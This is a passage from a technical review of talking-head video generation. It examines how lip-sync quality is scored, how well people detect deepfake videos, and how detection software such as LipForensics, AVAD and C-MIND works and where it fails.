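| LRS3 | 6.652 | 6.956 | 7.887 | 7.592 |
| ReSyncED | 6.659 | 7.767 | 8.126 | 7.047 |

Wav2Lip scores better than real video in seven of the eight comparisons. Prajwal and colleagues took this as evidence that its lip-sync was about as good as real video's, but for the videos in the last row, their own viewers rated Wav2Lip's sync at 3.98 out of 5 and real video's at 4.83.

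The gap on LRS2 is 0.35, less than the average change from re-encoding the sound. The consistent advantage is harder to dismiss. Wav2Lip was trained against a network that does nearly the same job as the SyncNet that scores it, and that training rewards any change that raises the network's sync score, whether or not a person would notice. Past a certain point, a better SyncNet score may only mean that the mouth movements are better fitted to this kind of network.

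In Tang's tests on HDTF, real video had an LSE-C of 7.72, lower than LatentSync (9.30), Wav2Lip (8.47) and HeyGen, a commercial service (8.24). Training against SyncNet probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Real speakers mumble and turn their heads, so a generator that always articulates clearly could score higher even without that training.

Tang's figures also show how much the score depends on the footage. Real studio recordings had an LSE-C of 4.02, about half the figure for real HDTF video. An LSE-C of 6 would therefore be well above the real studio recordings but well below real HDTF video, so a paper's score means little unless it also reports one for real clips from the same source.

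Other measures can mislead in the same way. Tang's system trains on LPIPS and on DISTS around the mouth, and it ranks first on both. The same 19 people also preferred its videos on all four questions, which supports the scores. Without such a vote, a reader could not tell a better system from one that had only been trained to score well on these measures.

### THEval: comparing the scores with human preference

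Quignon and colleagues tested the standard scores against human judgement and proposed a replacement, THEval. They collected 5,011 clips in six languages from 31 YouTube channels. They then generated about 85,000 videos with 17 systems, eight that work from speech and nine that copy the movement from a filmed face.

Raters watched two videos with the same sound and chose the one that looked more realistic. The 17 systems and real video make 153 pairs, and the study collected 3,519 ratings, or 23 for each pair. Raters agreed substantially, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

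THEval combines eight measures. Three rate the picture quality of the whole frame, the face and the mouth. Three measure how much the lips, head and eyebrows move. The last two check whether the lips stay still during silence and whether the mouth opens wider when the speech is louder. Each result becomes a score for similarity to real video:

$$s = 1 - \frac{|\text{system} - \text{real}|}{\text{real}}$$

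If real heads have a movement score of 2, systems with movement scores of 1 and 3 both get 0.5, so too much movement counts against a system as much as too little. The final score is the unweighted average of the eight scores.

| Measure | Correlation with human preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LSE-C | −0.164 | −0.613 to 0.388 |
| LSE-D | −0.269 | −0.675 to 0.282 |
| FID | 0.210 | −0.344 to 0.710 |
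| FVD | 0.289 | −0.321 to 0.782 |
| THEval lip-sync measure alone | 0.404 | −0.143 to 0.775 |
| THEval head movement alone | 0.763 | 0.418 to 0.942 |
| THEval final score | 0.870 | 0.648 to 0.967 |

The data do not establish Quignon and colleagues' conclusion that the SyncNet scores, LSE-C and LSE-D, correlate negatively with preference. The thousands of ratings are reduced to one preference figure per system, so each correlation uses about 17 points. The uncertainty intervals for both correlations include zero and moderate positive values.

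The sign of the LSE-D result is also ambiguous, because a lower distance is better. If Quignon and colleagues used raw distances, −0.269 would mean that viewers slightly preferred videos with better lip-sync scores, but if they first reversed the scale, it would mean that viewers slightly preferred videos with worse ones. They do not state which they did, but they interpret the result as disagreement between the metric and viewers, which suggests a reversed scale. That also fits better with the negative result for LSE-C, since the two scores usually rank systems in much the same order.

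Wav2Lip, which had the top SyncNet scores but was among the least preferred systems, has a large effect on these results. If it came first on LSE-C and last with viewers, removing it would move that correlation from −0.164 to almost exactly zero. Its very low head-movement score also suggests that the researchers ran it on still pictures instead of video, so viewers may have disliked the frozen head rather than the lips.

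THEval's own score has a stronger result, a correlation of 0.87 with viewers' rankings. Its p-values fit 18 data points rather than 17, so the calculation probably includes real video, which gets a perfect score by definition and which viewers presumably ranked first. Without real video, the correlation would fall only to about 0.85. The lip-sync measure's correlation would fall further, from 0.40 to about 0.29, no better than FVD's. The lip-sync measure compares mouth opening with loudness, so it can misjudge a loud *m*, which is made with closed lips.

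THEval predicts overall realism well for these 17 systems, mostly through its measures of picture quality and head movement. It is weaker evidence about lip-sync, because nobody asked the raters about the lips.

### Asking viewers about the lips

Stephen and colleagues had 180 people rate 324 clips from 13 systems on how well the mouth matched the speech, collecting 1,620 ratings. They first corrected any constant delay between audio and video, so the raters judged mouth shapes and not timing. LSE-C, an automatic lip-sync score, had a correlation of 0.34 with the raters' ranking of the systems. With only 13 systems, that is too low to rule out chance, but it gives no sign of a negative relationship.

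Their own measure, PVSync, correlated at 0.83. It scores each speech sound separately and calculates the share that falls below a threshold, which they had set using real footage before the study. A missing lip closure lasts only a fraction of a second, so it can have little effect on an average over the whole clip.

A second experiment suggests that SyncNet detects some bad mouth movements but misses most of those that viewers notice. Ninety-six people judged 400 half-second fragments, and the majority rejected 50 of them. The researchers set each measure to wrongly flag 16% of the acceptable fragments, the same rate as a single rater. At that setting, SyncNet's LSE-C score caught 38% of the rejected fragments, while random guessing would have caught about 16%. A single rater caught 59%, and PVSync's score for the worst sound in each fragment caught 70%.

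### LipScore

Bigata and colleagues, who developed KeyFace, proposed a different fix called LipScore. It runs a lip-reading network on the generated and real videos and calculates the cosine similarity between their last-layer features. The network was trained on six times as much data as SyncNet. LipScore fell steadily as the researchers delayed the video, even by small amounts, and hardly changed when they moved or rotated the picture.

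LipScore needs a real recording of the same speech, so it cannot score the mismatched pairs in the Wav2Lip test or a film dubbed into another language. It may also give a lower score to a mouth that forms the words correctly but in a different style from the original speaker.

Bigata and colleagues write that the lip reader's features better match human perception, and their published results allow a rough check. The correlation between their six systems' rankings by LipScore and by viewers' votes is 0.54 on HDTF and 0.77 on CelebV-Text. On HDTF, V-Express had the highest LipScore but came fourth in the vote. Six systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and the viewers were judging overall realism.

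### Benchmarks in 2026

The largest recent comparison, *Temporally-Aligned Evaluation for Audio-Driven Talking Head Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 systems on seven datasets. The researchers chose 100 clips from each of five standard collections. They added 60 difficult clips, with fast head movement, singing or objects in front of the face, and 40 clips of cartoons, sculptures and other unusual faces.

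Their main change is to stop comparing frame 50 of one video strictly with frame 50 of the other. They use a method called soft dynamic time warping, which can match a frame with an earlier or later one as long as the order stays the same. For two sequences *F* and *G*, the distance is

$$-\gamma \log \sum_{\pi}\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{(t,s)\in\pi} d(F_t, G_s)\Big)$$

where each π is one way of lining up the frames, and *d* is the difference between two matched frames. As γ approaches zero, the result approaches the total for the best alignment. Zhang and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer video, and apply it to picture similarity, identity, lip-sync and movement.

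Lip-focused systems such as Wav2Lip and MuseTalk led on PSNR, SSIM and the ordinary SyncNet scores. Systems that generate whole-face movement, such as Hallo and Hallo2, did better on FID, FVD and automatic ratings of picture and video quality. A paper could therefore make either group look better by choosing which scores to report.

The lip-sync gap between the groups narrowed with flexible timing, which Zhang and colleagues see as removing the effect of brief misalignments. That seems reasonable for picture quality and head movement, since a nod can come slightly late and still look natural. But timing is part of what a lip-sync score should measure, so a method that lines up the sound and the mouth before comparing them can hide a real error.

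LSE remains in wide use despite these problems. *SyncDPO* (2026) uses LSE-D and LSE-C as its main measures of speech synchronisation. *UniSync* (2026) also reports LSE-C, but adds a benchmark of difficult real-world footage and a generation success rate. *TBDub* (2026), however, treats the two scores as diagnostic, because systems that train with a synchronisation network can overfit to them. It also uses human ratings of lip-sync.

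## Whether people can tell

In published tests, viewers' average accuracy at recognising a single video as fake ranges from about the level of guessing to almost 90%, depending heavily on the videos and on how researchers asked the question. Preference ratings such as THEval's don't measure this ability, because they show which of two videos looks more realistic.

### The 2019 real-or-fake test

Vougioukas and colleagues put 24 clips online, 12 real and 12 made by their three-discriminator GAN, and asked visitors to label each one as real or generated. The 66 participants got 52% right on average. Across 1,584 answers, guessing would usually score between 47.5% and 52.5%, so the result is consistent with guessing.

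The test conditions made the GAN's videos harder to detect. Its frames are very small, and the clips last only a few seconds and come from controlled recordings in GRID, TCD-TIMIT and CREMA-D. Vougioukas and colleagues left out the broadcast clips of LRW because they had no permission to post them. Viewers also didn't know the speakers, so they could not compare the voice or manner with memories of the real person. A real person reciting a six-word GRID phrase may look a little artificial too, which makes the task harder regardless of how good the fakes are.

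The paper reports only the combined score, which would be about 50% whether viewers called almost every clip real or guessed at random.

### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can tell real videos from fake ones and which answer they favour. It assumes that each video gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that the viewer answers "fake" when this impression passes a personal threshold. The impressions from real and fake videos form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is *d′*. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres is *c*, which is positive when the viewer leans towards "real".

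$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})\big]$$

TPR is the share of fakes the viewer catches, and FPR is the share of real videos the viewer wrongly calls fake. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 20 real and 20 fake videos from FakeAVCeleb, a dataset in which the picture, the voice or both may be fake. On first viewing, participants identified 51.05% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 24.45% of the real videos, for an overall accuracy of 63.3%. These two rates correspond to *z* values of 0.03 and −0.69, which give a sensitivity (*d′*) of 0.72 and a response bias (*c*) of 0.33.

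A more suspicious viewer might catch 75.55% of the fakes but also flag 48.95% of the real videos. This viewer has the same accuracy and the same *d′* as the first, who lets half the fakes through, but *c* is −0.33.

Accuracy also depends on how common fakes are. If 10 videos in 1,000 are fake, a viewer who assumes every video is real will be right 99% of the time. A viewer who performs as people did in the experiment will flag about 5 fakes and 242 real videos, so about 98% of the flagged videos will be real.

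With still pictures, people's bias towards judging faces real can be so strong that generated faces seem more authentic than photographs. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) reports that this bias is stronger in older adults.

### What recent studies found

*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest recent set of experiments, five in all with 2,215 people, mostly using real and invented speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In the first, the researchers told 501 participants that half the speeches were fake, and told them the right answer after each one. In the second, 302 people were told neither, and some of the fakes used a text-to-speech program fine-tuned on the presidents' voices.

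For *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) collected ten real and ten fake videos of public figures from sources such as YouTube. The fakes included face swaps, lip-sync edits and faces driven by another person's movements. Each of 195 adults, mostly in their twenties, judged two real videos and two fakes.

The table also includes results from the second half of Hashmi and colleagues' experiment, in which the same 110 people judged videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), a 2020 dataset. The values of *d′* and *c* are calculated from the published average rates.

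| Test | Fakes caught | Real videos accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, first experiment | 87% | 85% | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Groh and colleagues, text-to-speech fakes | 72% | 86% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Chen and Goh | 72% | 79% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, FakeAVCeleb | 51% | 76% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, DFDC | 47% | 72% | 0.5 | 0.3 |

All five groups did better than chance. Scores were highest for famous speakers, but the studies differ in too many ways to say that fame is the reason. In four of the five tests, participants tended to answer "real". This tendency disappeared when Groh and colleagues told participants that half the speeches were fake.

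*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis originally titled *As good as chance*, found much worse performance across 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 57.3% for video and 55.5% across video, images, sound and text. Diel and colleagues describe both as chance level because the 95% intervals include 50%. However, the interval for video runs from 47.8% to 66.6%, so it fits a modest ability as well as it fits guessing.

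Fakes vary so much that an average detection rate is a poor guide to how easily people can spot any particular one. *Is this real?* (2026) gives a range of 58% to 89% for earlier studies of video. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* (2024) cites a single experiment in which viewers detected 71% of lower-quality fakes and only 24% of high-quality ones.

### Tests with newer generators

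Most of the videos in these studies are older than the best current systems. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) included videos from more recent systems, among them VASA-1. They asked 271 people to rate silent five-second clips on a five-point scale from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera", and averaged the ratings for each clip (about 17 per clip).

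In the group of fakes that contained VASA-1, viewers' averaged ratings usually ranked a fake as more suspicious than a real video (AUC 0.91). Yet only 47.5% of these fakes were rated suspicious enough to be classified as fake, and none of the real videos were.

Hasan and colleagues also report a *d′* of 6.3 for this group, which is not credible. The group had no false alarms, which makes *z* infinite, so the result depends on the tiny number the researchers substituted for zero. A common correction, counting half a false alarm among the 40 real clips, gives a *d′* of about 2.2.

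Even that result is for a crowd, which does better than one person because averaging cancels out individual mistakes. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of synthetic speech, the AUC was 0.74 for individual listeners' answers and 0.96 for the averaged ones.

In the same experiment by Hasan and colleagues, the viewers' AUC was more than 8 points higher on high-resolution clips than on low-resolution ones. This is another reason the 2019 result may not apply to full-size video.

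In *Avatar V*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a current diffusion system that they developed at the company HeyGen. They showed three trained annotators 18 pairs of videos, each containing a real recording and a generated version, and the annotators picked the real one 77.8% of the time. Choosing between two videos is easier than judging one alone, and under the signal detection model this score corresponds to about 71% on single videos. With only 54 judgments, the true figure could be ten points higher or lower.

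The paper emphasises that at least one annotator chose the generated video in 61% of pairs. If three people each err at random 22% of the time, at least one will be wrong on 53% of pairs, so this figure adds little to the first.

Older generators can still fool people when they change only the mouth. Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, replaced the speech in short clips from LRS3 and redrew the lips with Wav2Lip. Ten observers correctly judged only 37% of the clips in one set of these fakes and 35% in another. A viewer who tends to answer "real" will score lower on fakes but higher on genuine clips, so scores below 50% on fakes alone do not mean that guessing would have been better overall. Ten people are also too few for a firm estimate.

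*FakeParts* (2025) found something similar with video that AI had partly altered, though not specifically talking faces. Its 80 participants were right 75.3% of the time but had trouble with inpainting, in which a program fills in one region of the picture, as Wav2Lip does with the mouth.

Professional experience may not be enough to spot a fake either. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, a professor who builds detection tools, no longer trusts his own eyes.

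### What viewers notice

Bad timing between lips and voice is an obvious thing to look for. Viewers notice it when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late, according to BT.1359, a broadcasting recommendation from the International Telecommunication Union. At 25 frames a second, that is about one frame early or three frames late. People probably tolerate late sound better because sound travels more slowly than light, so they always see distant events slightly before hearing them.

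Working systems can easily stay within these limits. SyncNet estimated the same one-frame offset for the three-discriminator GAN's GRID videos as for the real ones. Viewers would easily notice the frame-by-frame GAN's eight-frame error on TCD-TIMIT. But a slow connection can also delay the sound of a genuine video, so a constant lag is poor evidence of a fake.

The voice seems to matter more than the picture. In the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, accuracy depended on what participants received:

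| Form of the speech | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% |
| Silent video | 64% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% |
| Sound alone | 81% |
| Video with sound | 86% |

Adding sound to the silent video raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, while adding the picture to the sound raised it by only 5. The speakers had two of the best-known voices in the United States, so the voice may help less with a stranger. It also helps less when software imitates it well. In the second experiment, viewers caught 83% of the fakes voiced by an actor but 72% of those with a text-to-speech voice.

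The speaker's words are a weak clue. The first experiment had 501 recruits and another 41,313 visitors who found it online by themselves. With only a transcript, these visitors were right 43% of the time.

Chen and Goh asked participants which clues they had used. People who cited the look of the face were right about 84% of fakes and 78% of real videos. Those who cited the tone of voice were right about 69% of fakes and 81% of real videos. Those who cited production quality were right about only 48% of fakes and 41% of real videos, and they tended to be overconfident. Participants could tick several clues, and in about 80% of judgments of fakes they combined visual and vocal clues with background knowledge, so the figures do not isolate the effect of any one clue.

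Viewers seem to judge the face as a whole. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* notes that people detect fewer fakes when the face is upside down or partly hidden. Those changes would matter less if people were looking for small flaws.

The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with the subject affects detection. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a systematic review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), lists it as a factor, but in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a 2023 experiment, knowing the actor made no measurable difference. Background knowledge may also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. When Chen and Goh's participants used only background knowledge and visual clues, they were right about 95% of fakes but only 50% of real videos, though these figures are based on 39 and 18 judgments respectively.

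### Confidence and training

People often misjudge videos without feeling unsure. Chen and Goh's participants rated their confidence at 3.57 out of 5 for real videos and 3.56 for fakes, although they made more mistakes on the fakes. Hashmi and colleagues asked participants for a single confidence percentage after each dataset. The average was 77.6% for FakeAVCeleb and 76.7% for DFDC, about 12 and 13 points above their accuracy. More confident participants did somewhat better on FakeAVCeleb (a correlation of 0.36), but confidence had no clear relation to accuracy on DFDC.

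Practice with feedback brings modest gains. Hashmi and colleagues gave participants the right answer after every video and then showed them the same videos again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on FakeAVCeleb and from 59.5% to 68.2% on DFDC, although participants also changed about a fifth of their correct answers to wrong ones. They could have improved just by remembering some of the answers, so the study doesn't show that they would do better on new videos.

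On FakeAVCeleb, sensitivity (*d′*) rose from 0.72 to 0.95 and the response criterion (*c*) fell from 0.33 to 0.19. Participants therefore seem to have become better at telling real videos from fake ones and more willing to say "fake".

Other results are mixed. In *Warning*, listening to examples of synthetic speech beforehand raised the AUC only from 0.74 to 0.76. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% in experiments that tried to improve detection, but the methods included help from AI and exaggerated fakes as well as training. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.2% for such experiments with faces. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) also describes the gains from brief training as modest.

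In one experiment that Groh and colleagues cite, media literacy training raised scores by 24 percentage points. But the training may have done little more than make people suspicious, because the experiment used 25 fakes and only 4 real videos. Anyone who answered "fake" every time would have scored 86%.

### When nobody mentions fakes

In nearly all of these tests, people are asked directly whether a video is real, which prompts them to look for faults. In ordinary viewing, people focus on the message, and fakes are probably much rarer than in most experiments, where about half the videos are fake.

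Distraction can remove most of the advantage. Groh and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lovato and colleagues that first asked people how likeable they found videos from the DFDC dataset, and only afterwards whether the person in them was real. People answered the second question with 51% accuracy. A fraud victim looking at a fake face on a call is in a similar position, and also has to follow a conversation.

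In their fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues asked participants only what came to mind after each speech. Some raised doubts about authenticity without being prompted, and participants again judged better with sound and video than with a transcript.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that most people failed to identify the single deepfake even after a warning. Confidence, heavy internet use and prior awareness of deepfakes made no measurable difference. Older participants did slightly better, by 3.3 percentage points for every ten years of age, although the University of Florida's findings on still faces would suggest the opposite.

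## What detection software looks for

Lip-sync edits leave fewer flaws for detection software to find than face swaps. A face swap redraws most of the face and has to keep the new identity consistent across frames. In *PIA* (2025), the features that face-recognition software extracts from consecutive frames stay 2 to 6 units apart in real video but jump by 8 to 12 near the start of fakes, especially face swaps. A lip-sync edit keeps the real person's identity, eyes, hair and background. Its flaws appear only around the mouth (*Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes*, 2025). Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, also describes face swaps as relatively crude and lip-sync edits as subtler.

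Software that searches for traces of image generators can rate real videos as more suspicious than lip-synced ones. In *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026), She, Liu and colleagues ran two such detectors, NPR and FreqNet, on their own dataset of generated talking faces and got AUCs of 0.14 and 0.09, where 0.5 is chance. Both detectors passed nearly every frame as real, and gave real frames a higher average suspicion score (0.028) than fake ones (0.002). Their developers had trained them on wholly generated pictures, which contain unusual fine-grained patterns. Lip-sync generators smooth the mouth, so the natural texture of real lips looks more like those patterns than the fake lips do.

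Detection software can check whether the lips match the sound, but Wav2Lip and many later generators were trained against a network that makes the same check. When Zong and colleagues used the lip-sync network SyncNet as a fake detector, it flagged about 80% of Wav2Lip videos and 74% of real ones, so it barely separated the two.

### Missing blinks

*In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) proposed blinking as one of the first cues for detecting AI-generated faces. A person at rest blinks about 17 times a minute, but people rarely publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut. Face-swap networks trained on published photographs therefore had few examples of closed eyes to learn from.

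Some detection software tracks blinking, because a long stretch without a blink suggests a fake. It finds the face in each frame, straightens it and crops the eyes. A convolutional network extracts features from each crop, and a recurrent network combines them with features from earlier frames to estimate whether the eye is open or closed.

Li and colleagues' program told open eyes from closed ones with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for the eye aspect ratio. These figures don't measure how well it tells real videos from fake ones. Li and colleagues also made 49 face-swapped videos, but they gave no detection rate for them.

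Blink rates also vary a lot. People blink about 26 times a minute in conversation but only 4.5 times a minute while reading (the paper's "4.5 blinks/second" is an obvious error). If blinks came at random, a ten-second clip of someone reading a speech would have a 47% chance of containing no blinks.

Li and colleagues expected forgers to add realistic blinks. By 2019, the three-discriminator GAN already blinked about as often as real speakers. Lip-sync editing never had a problem with missing or unrealistic blinks, because the blinks come from the original footage.

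### Lips that stay open on *m*, *b* and *p*

Most phonemes allow some variation in mouth shape, but *m*, *b* and *p* require the lips to close completely. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that checks whether the lips close on these sounds.

Speech-recognition software first transcribes the audio, and a person corrects the transcript. A second program works out when each phoneme begins. For every *m*, *b* or *p*, the detector checks six frames around the start of the sound for at least one with closed lips. It first tries shifting the whole soundtrack by up to a second in either direction, so that a harmless delay does not count as evidence of a fake.

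| Videos | Sounds with closed lips | Missed closures per second |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.7% | 0.001 |
| Made with the *Synthesizing Obama* method | 76.8% | 0.15 |
| Short edits made by typing new words | 70.2% | 0.11 |
| Longer edits made by typing new words | 18.7% | 0.43 |
| Four fakes found online | 90.9% | 0.05 |

The detector flags a video if its share of missed mouth closures is above the 0.3% found in real footage. A single miss is enough to flag a 30-second clip. When people judged the mouths by eye, this rule caught 97.8% of the 30-second *Synthesizing Obama* clips and wrongly flagged 4% of real ones. But those fakes miss a closure only about once every seven seconds, so most three-second clips would contain none.

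Agarwal and colleagues also automated the check by measuring brightness along a vertical line through the mouth. Closed lips give a fairly even skin tone, while an open mouth adds bright teeth and a dark gap. At 30 seconds, the automatic version caught 97.0% of the same fakes and wrongly flagged 6.6% of real clips. Blur makes it less accurate. When the researchers halved the resolution and enlarged the video again, the program classified only 83.8% of mouths correctly, because narrow gaps between the lips had disappeared.

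One test checks whether the mouth closes on three sounds, but a generator can learn to close it. *NPVForensics* (2023) describes fakes that already do this, and examines other phonemes instead, whose mouth shapes are harder to check because they vary with the neighbouring sounds. Missed closures are still of some use as a cue, since *PIA* found them in several lip-synced videos in 2025, and Stephen and colleagues found them in 2026 when they tested PVSync.

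### Reusing a lip-reading network

In *Lips Don't Lie* (2020), Haliassos, Vougioukas and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with a network that had learned how real mouths move. Their team included all three creators of the three-discriminator GAN. They started with a network trained to lip-read the single words in LRW, a task that depends on small movements of the lips, teeth and tongue, and adapted it to detect fakes.

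The LipForensics detector takes a clip of 25 greyscale frames of the mouth, without sound. The first part of the network turns each frame into 512 numbers. The second part processes the sequence and outputs the probability that the clip is fake. The program then averages the probabilities across the whole video.

Haliassos and colleagues froze the first part and trained only the second on real and fake videos, for much the same reason that Wav2Lip's sync expert was frozen. The average AUC on four datasets not used in training was 0.88 with the first part frozen, 0.83 when they fine-tuned the whole network, and 0.74 without any lip-reading training.

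Mouth movement also survives compression better than fine visual detail. Across five strengths of video compression, LipForensics, which analyzes mouth movement, had an average AUC of 0.96. Face X-ray, which looks for the seam where a pasted face meets the original picture, averaged 0.55.

The fakes in these experiments were face swaps and videos with copied expressions, not speech-driven faces. LipForensics also cannot tell whether a natural-looking mouth matches the words being spoken, because it receives no audio. Some newer generators are also trained with lip-reading networks. *Audio-Visual Speech Representation Expert for Enhanced Talking Face Video Generation and Evaluation* (2024) describes one that uses AV-HuBERT, a network trained on speech and mouth movement together. Such training probably removes some of the odd movements that LipForensics detects.

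### Learning what real synchronisation looks like

Detectors trained on fakes tend to learn the faults of particular generators. *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Chen and Owens, 2023) presents a detector, AVAD, that avoids this by training only on real video. AVAD learns how lips and sound normally line up and flags videos that depart from the pattern.

Because genuine video can also have a fixed delay, AVAD examines how the delay changes over time. One network compares each 0.2-second piece of video with the sound at 31 offsets, from 15 frames early to 15 frames late. It converts the match scores φ into probabilities:

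$$S(i,j)=\frac{\exp \phi(V_i,A_j)}{\sum_{k=i-15}^{i+15}\exp \phi(V_i,A_k)}$$

*V<sub>i</sub>* is the video around frame *i*, *A<sub>j</sub>* is the sound around frame *j*, and *S* is the probability that the two belong together. The probability spreads over more offsets when the mouth is unclear.

A second network works through two seconds of these probabilities and predicts the next frame's values from the earlier ones. Its error for a frame is

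$$-\sum_{j} x_j \log \hat{x}_j$$

where *x* is the measured probability of each offset and *x̂* is the predicted one. Suppose a video has been running three frames late, and the network gives that delay a probability of 0.8 for the next frame. If the delay stays at three frames, the error is 0.22. If it jumps to an offset with a predicted probability of 0.01, the error is 4.6. A video with a high total error is suspicious. Training consists of lowering the error on real speech, so it needs neither fakes nor labels.

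AVAD's AUC was 0.945 on FakeAVCeleb videos with altered faces. Wav2Lip had redrawn the lips in all of these videos, which left unusual patterns of delay between the sound and the lips despite high SyncNet scores. A simpler model that judged each frame's delay separately scored 0.86. RealForensics, a detector trained on labelled fakes, scored slightly higher than AVAD, at 0.971. AVAD scored 0.87 on Korean speech after training only on English.

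Feng and colleagues acknowledge that AVAD is poorly suited to fakes whose lips and sound stay consistently aligned. On the newer dataset that She and colleagues built, its AUC was 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means the fakes usually fitted AVAD's model of normal synchronisation better than the real videos did.

*SpeechForensics* (2025) compares speech content as well as timing. Its network learns from sound and mouth movement together by predicting hidden parts of the input. The audio side has only one layer, so that the network does not rely too much on the sound. This detector held up better on the newer dataset, with an AUC of 0.95 after She and colleagues trained it further on that data.

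LipFD, the detector in *Lips Are Lying* (2024), learns from labelled fakes and compares lip movement with a spectrogram of the sound. In tests by She and colleagues, it scored an AUC of 0.96 on AVLips, the dataset released with it, but 0.44 on their own dataset, even after they retrained it on examples from the same source. A detector should not do worse than chance on the kind of data it was trained on, so the retraining may not have worked.

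### In sync, but saying something else

Replacing what a person says does not always disturb the timing between lips and sound. The Wav2Lip fakes that observers in Zong and colleagues' study usually took for real come from SyncSpeech, a dataset for testing whether the lips still reveal the change. It also contains clips in which the researchers replaced the soundtrack but not the picture. Half of the replacement recordings came from the speaker in the original clip, so a mismatched voice could not reveal those fakes.

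Their detector, C-MIND, turns the sound and the mouth into two lists of numbers for each frame, *a* and *v*. It then gives a classifier both lists, their products and their differences:

$$c_t = [\,a_t;\; v_t;\; a_t \odot v_t;\; |a_t - v_t|\,]$$

Corresponding entries of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product of 0.72 and a difference of 0.1, while entries of 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.09 and a difference of 0.8. The table shows the share of clips each system judged correctly, including a version that summarised the whole clip before comparing sound and lips.

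| Clips | C-MIND | Whole-clip version | SyncNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.1% | 93.1% | 25.6% |
| Real picture, replaced speech | 95.8% | 6.3% | 79.1% |
| Wav2Lip | 94.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Video-Retalking, a generator not used in training | 82.8% | – | 80.2% |

The whole-clip version missed nearly all the swapped soundtracks, so the evidence must be in short moments that are lost in an average. C-MIND flagged about 1% of real clips and SyncNet flagged 74%, so Zong and colleagues understate the difference when they describe C-MIND's result on Video-Retalking as only moderately better than SyncNet's.

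The experiment shows less clearly what C-MIND detects in a redrawn mouth. C-MIND was trained on 20,000 fakes, including Wav2Lip's output, so it may have learned visual traces of Wav2Lip as well as errors in pronunciation. The swapped soundtracks have no such traces, but their timing is wrong too. The drop of 11 percentage points on Video-Retalking suggests that at least part of the signal is specific to Wav2Lip.

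### Singing

Singers hold vowels, stretch words to fit a rhythm and perform over instruments. This changes how mouth movements relate to the sound, so a detector trained on ordinary speech may misclassify real singing as fake.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Talking to Singing*, collected 2,600 real singing clips and generated 3,000 fake ones with three diffusion systems, including Hallo2. For a controlled test, they used a single generator, MEMO, to make 500 talking and 500 singing videos of the same people.

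| Detector | AUC on talking | AUC on singing |
|---|---|---|
| AVAD | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| AVH-Align | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| T-AVFD | 0.89 | 0.80 |

AVH-Align, which also learns only from real video, went from useful to worse than guessing on singing, even though the generator had not changed. Retraining it on real singing raised its AUC on the main singing dataset from 0.37 to 0.64, but lowered its AUC on the talking videos in AVLips from 0.85 to 0.53. The network seems to learn what is normal for one kind of performance rather than a general rule about how mouth movements relate to sound.

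Liu and colleagues designed T-AVFD to rely less on synchronisation. It combines lip-reading features with a measure of whether the face better matches descriptions such as "a real human face" or "a fake human face". Removing the face features lowered its AUC to 0.45 on singing videos but hardly changed it on talking videos. This means nearly all the useful evidence in the singing videos came from the appearance of the face.

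### LipDA: do the lips fit the head?

She and colleagues looked for a cue that better lip-sync would not remove. When people speak, their heads make small movements that go with the rhythm of their speech and the movements of their mouths. Most generators base the lip movements on the audio but take the head movements from another source, such as the original footage, another person's video or a random sample. LipDA tests whether the lip and head movements fit together.

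The detector works on five frames at a time. One network turns crops of the lips into an embedding *O<sub>l</sub>*. Another turns the positions of 468 points on the face into an embedding *O<sub>p</sub>*, which is meant to represent head movement. The contrastive loss pulls the two together for real videos and pushes them apart for fakes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{align}=\mathbb{E}_{real}\big[\lVert O_p-O_l\rVert^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{fake}\big[\max\big(0,\;\gamma-\lVert O_p-O_l\rVert^2\big)\big]$$

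This loss works like SyncNet's, with real and fake videos in place of matched and mismatched pairs and γ as the margin. A classifier then uses both embeddings to classify the video as real or fake, and its loss is added to the first.

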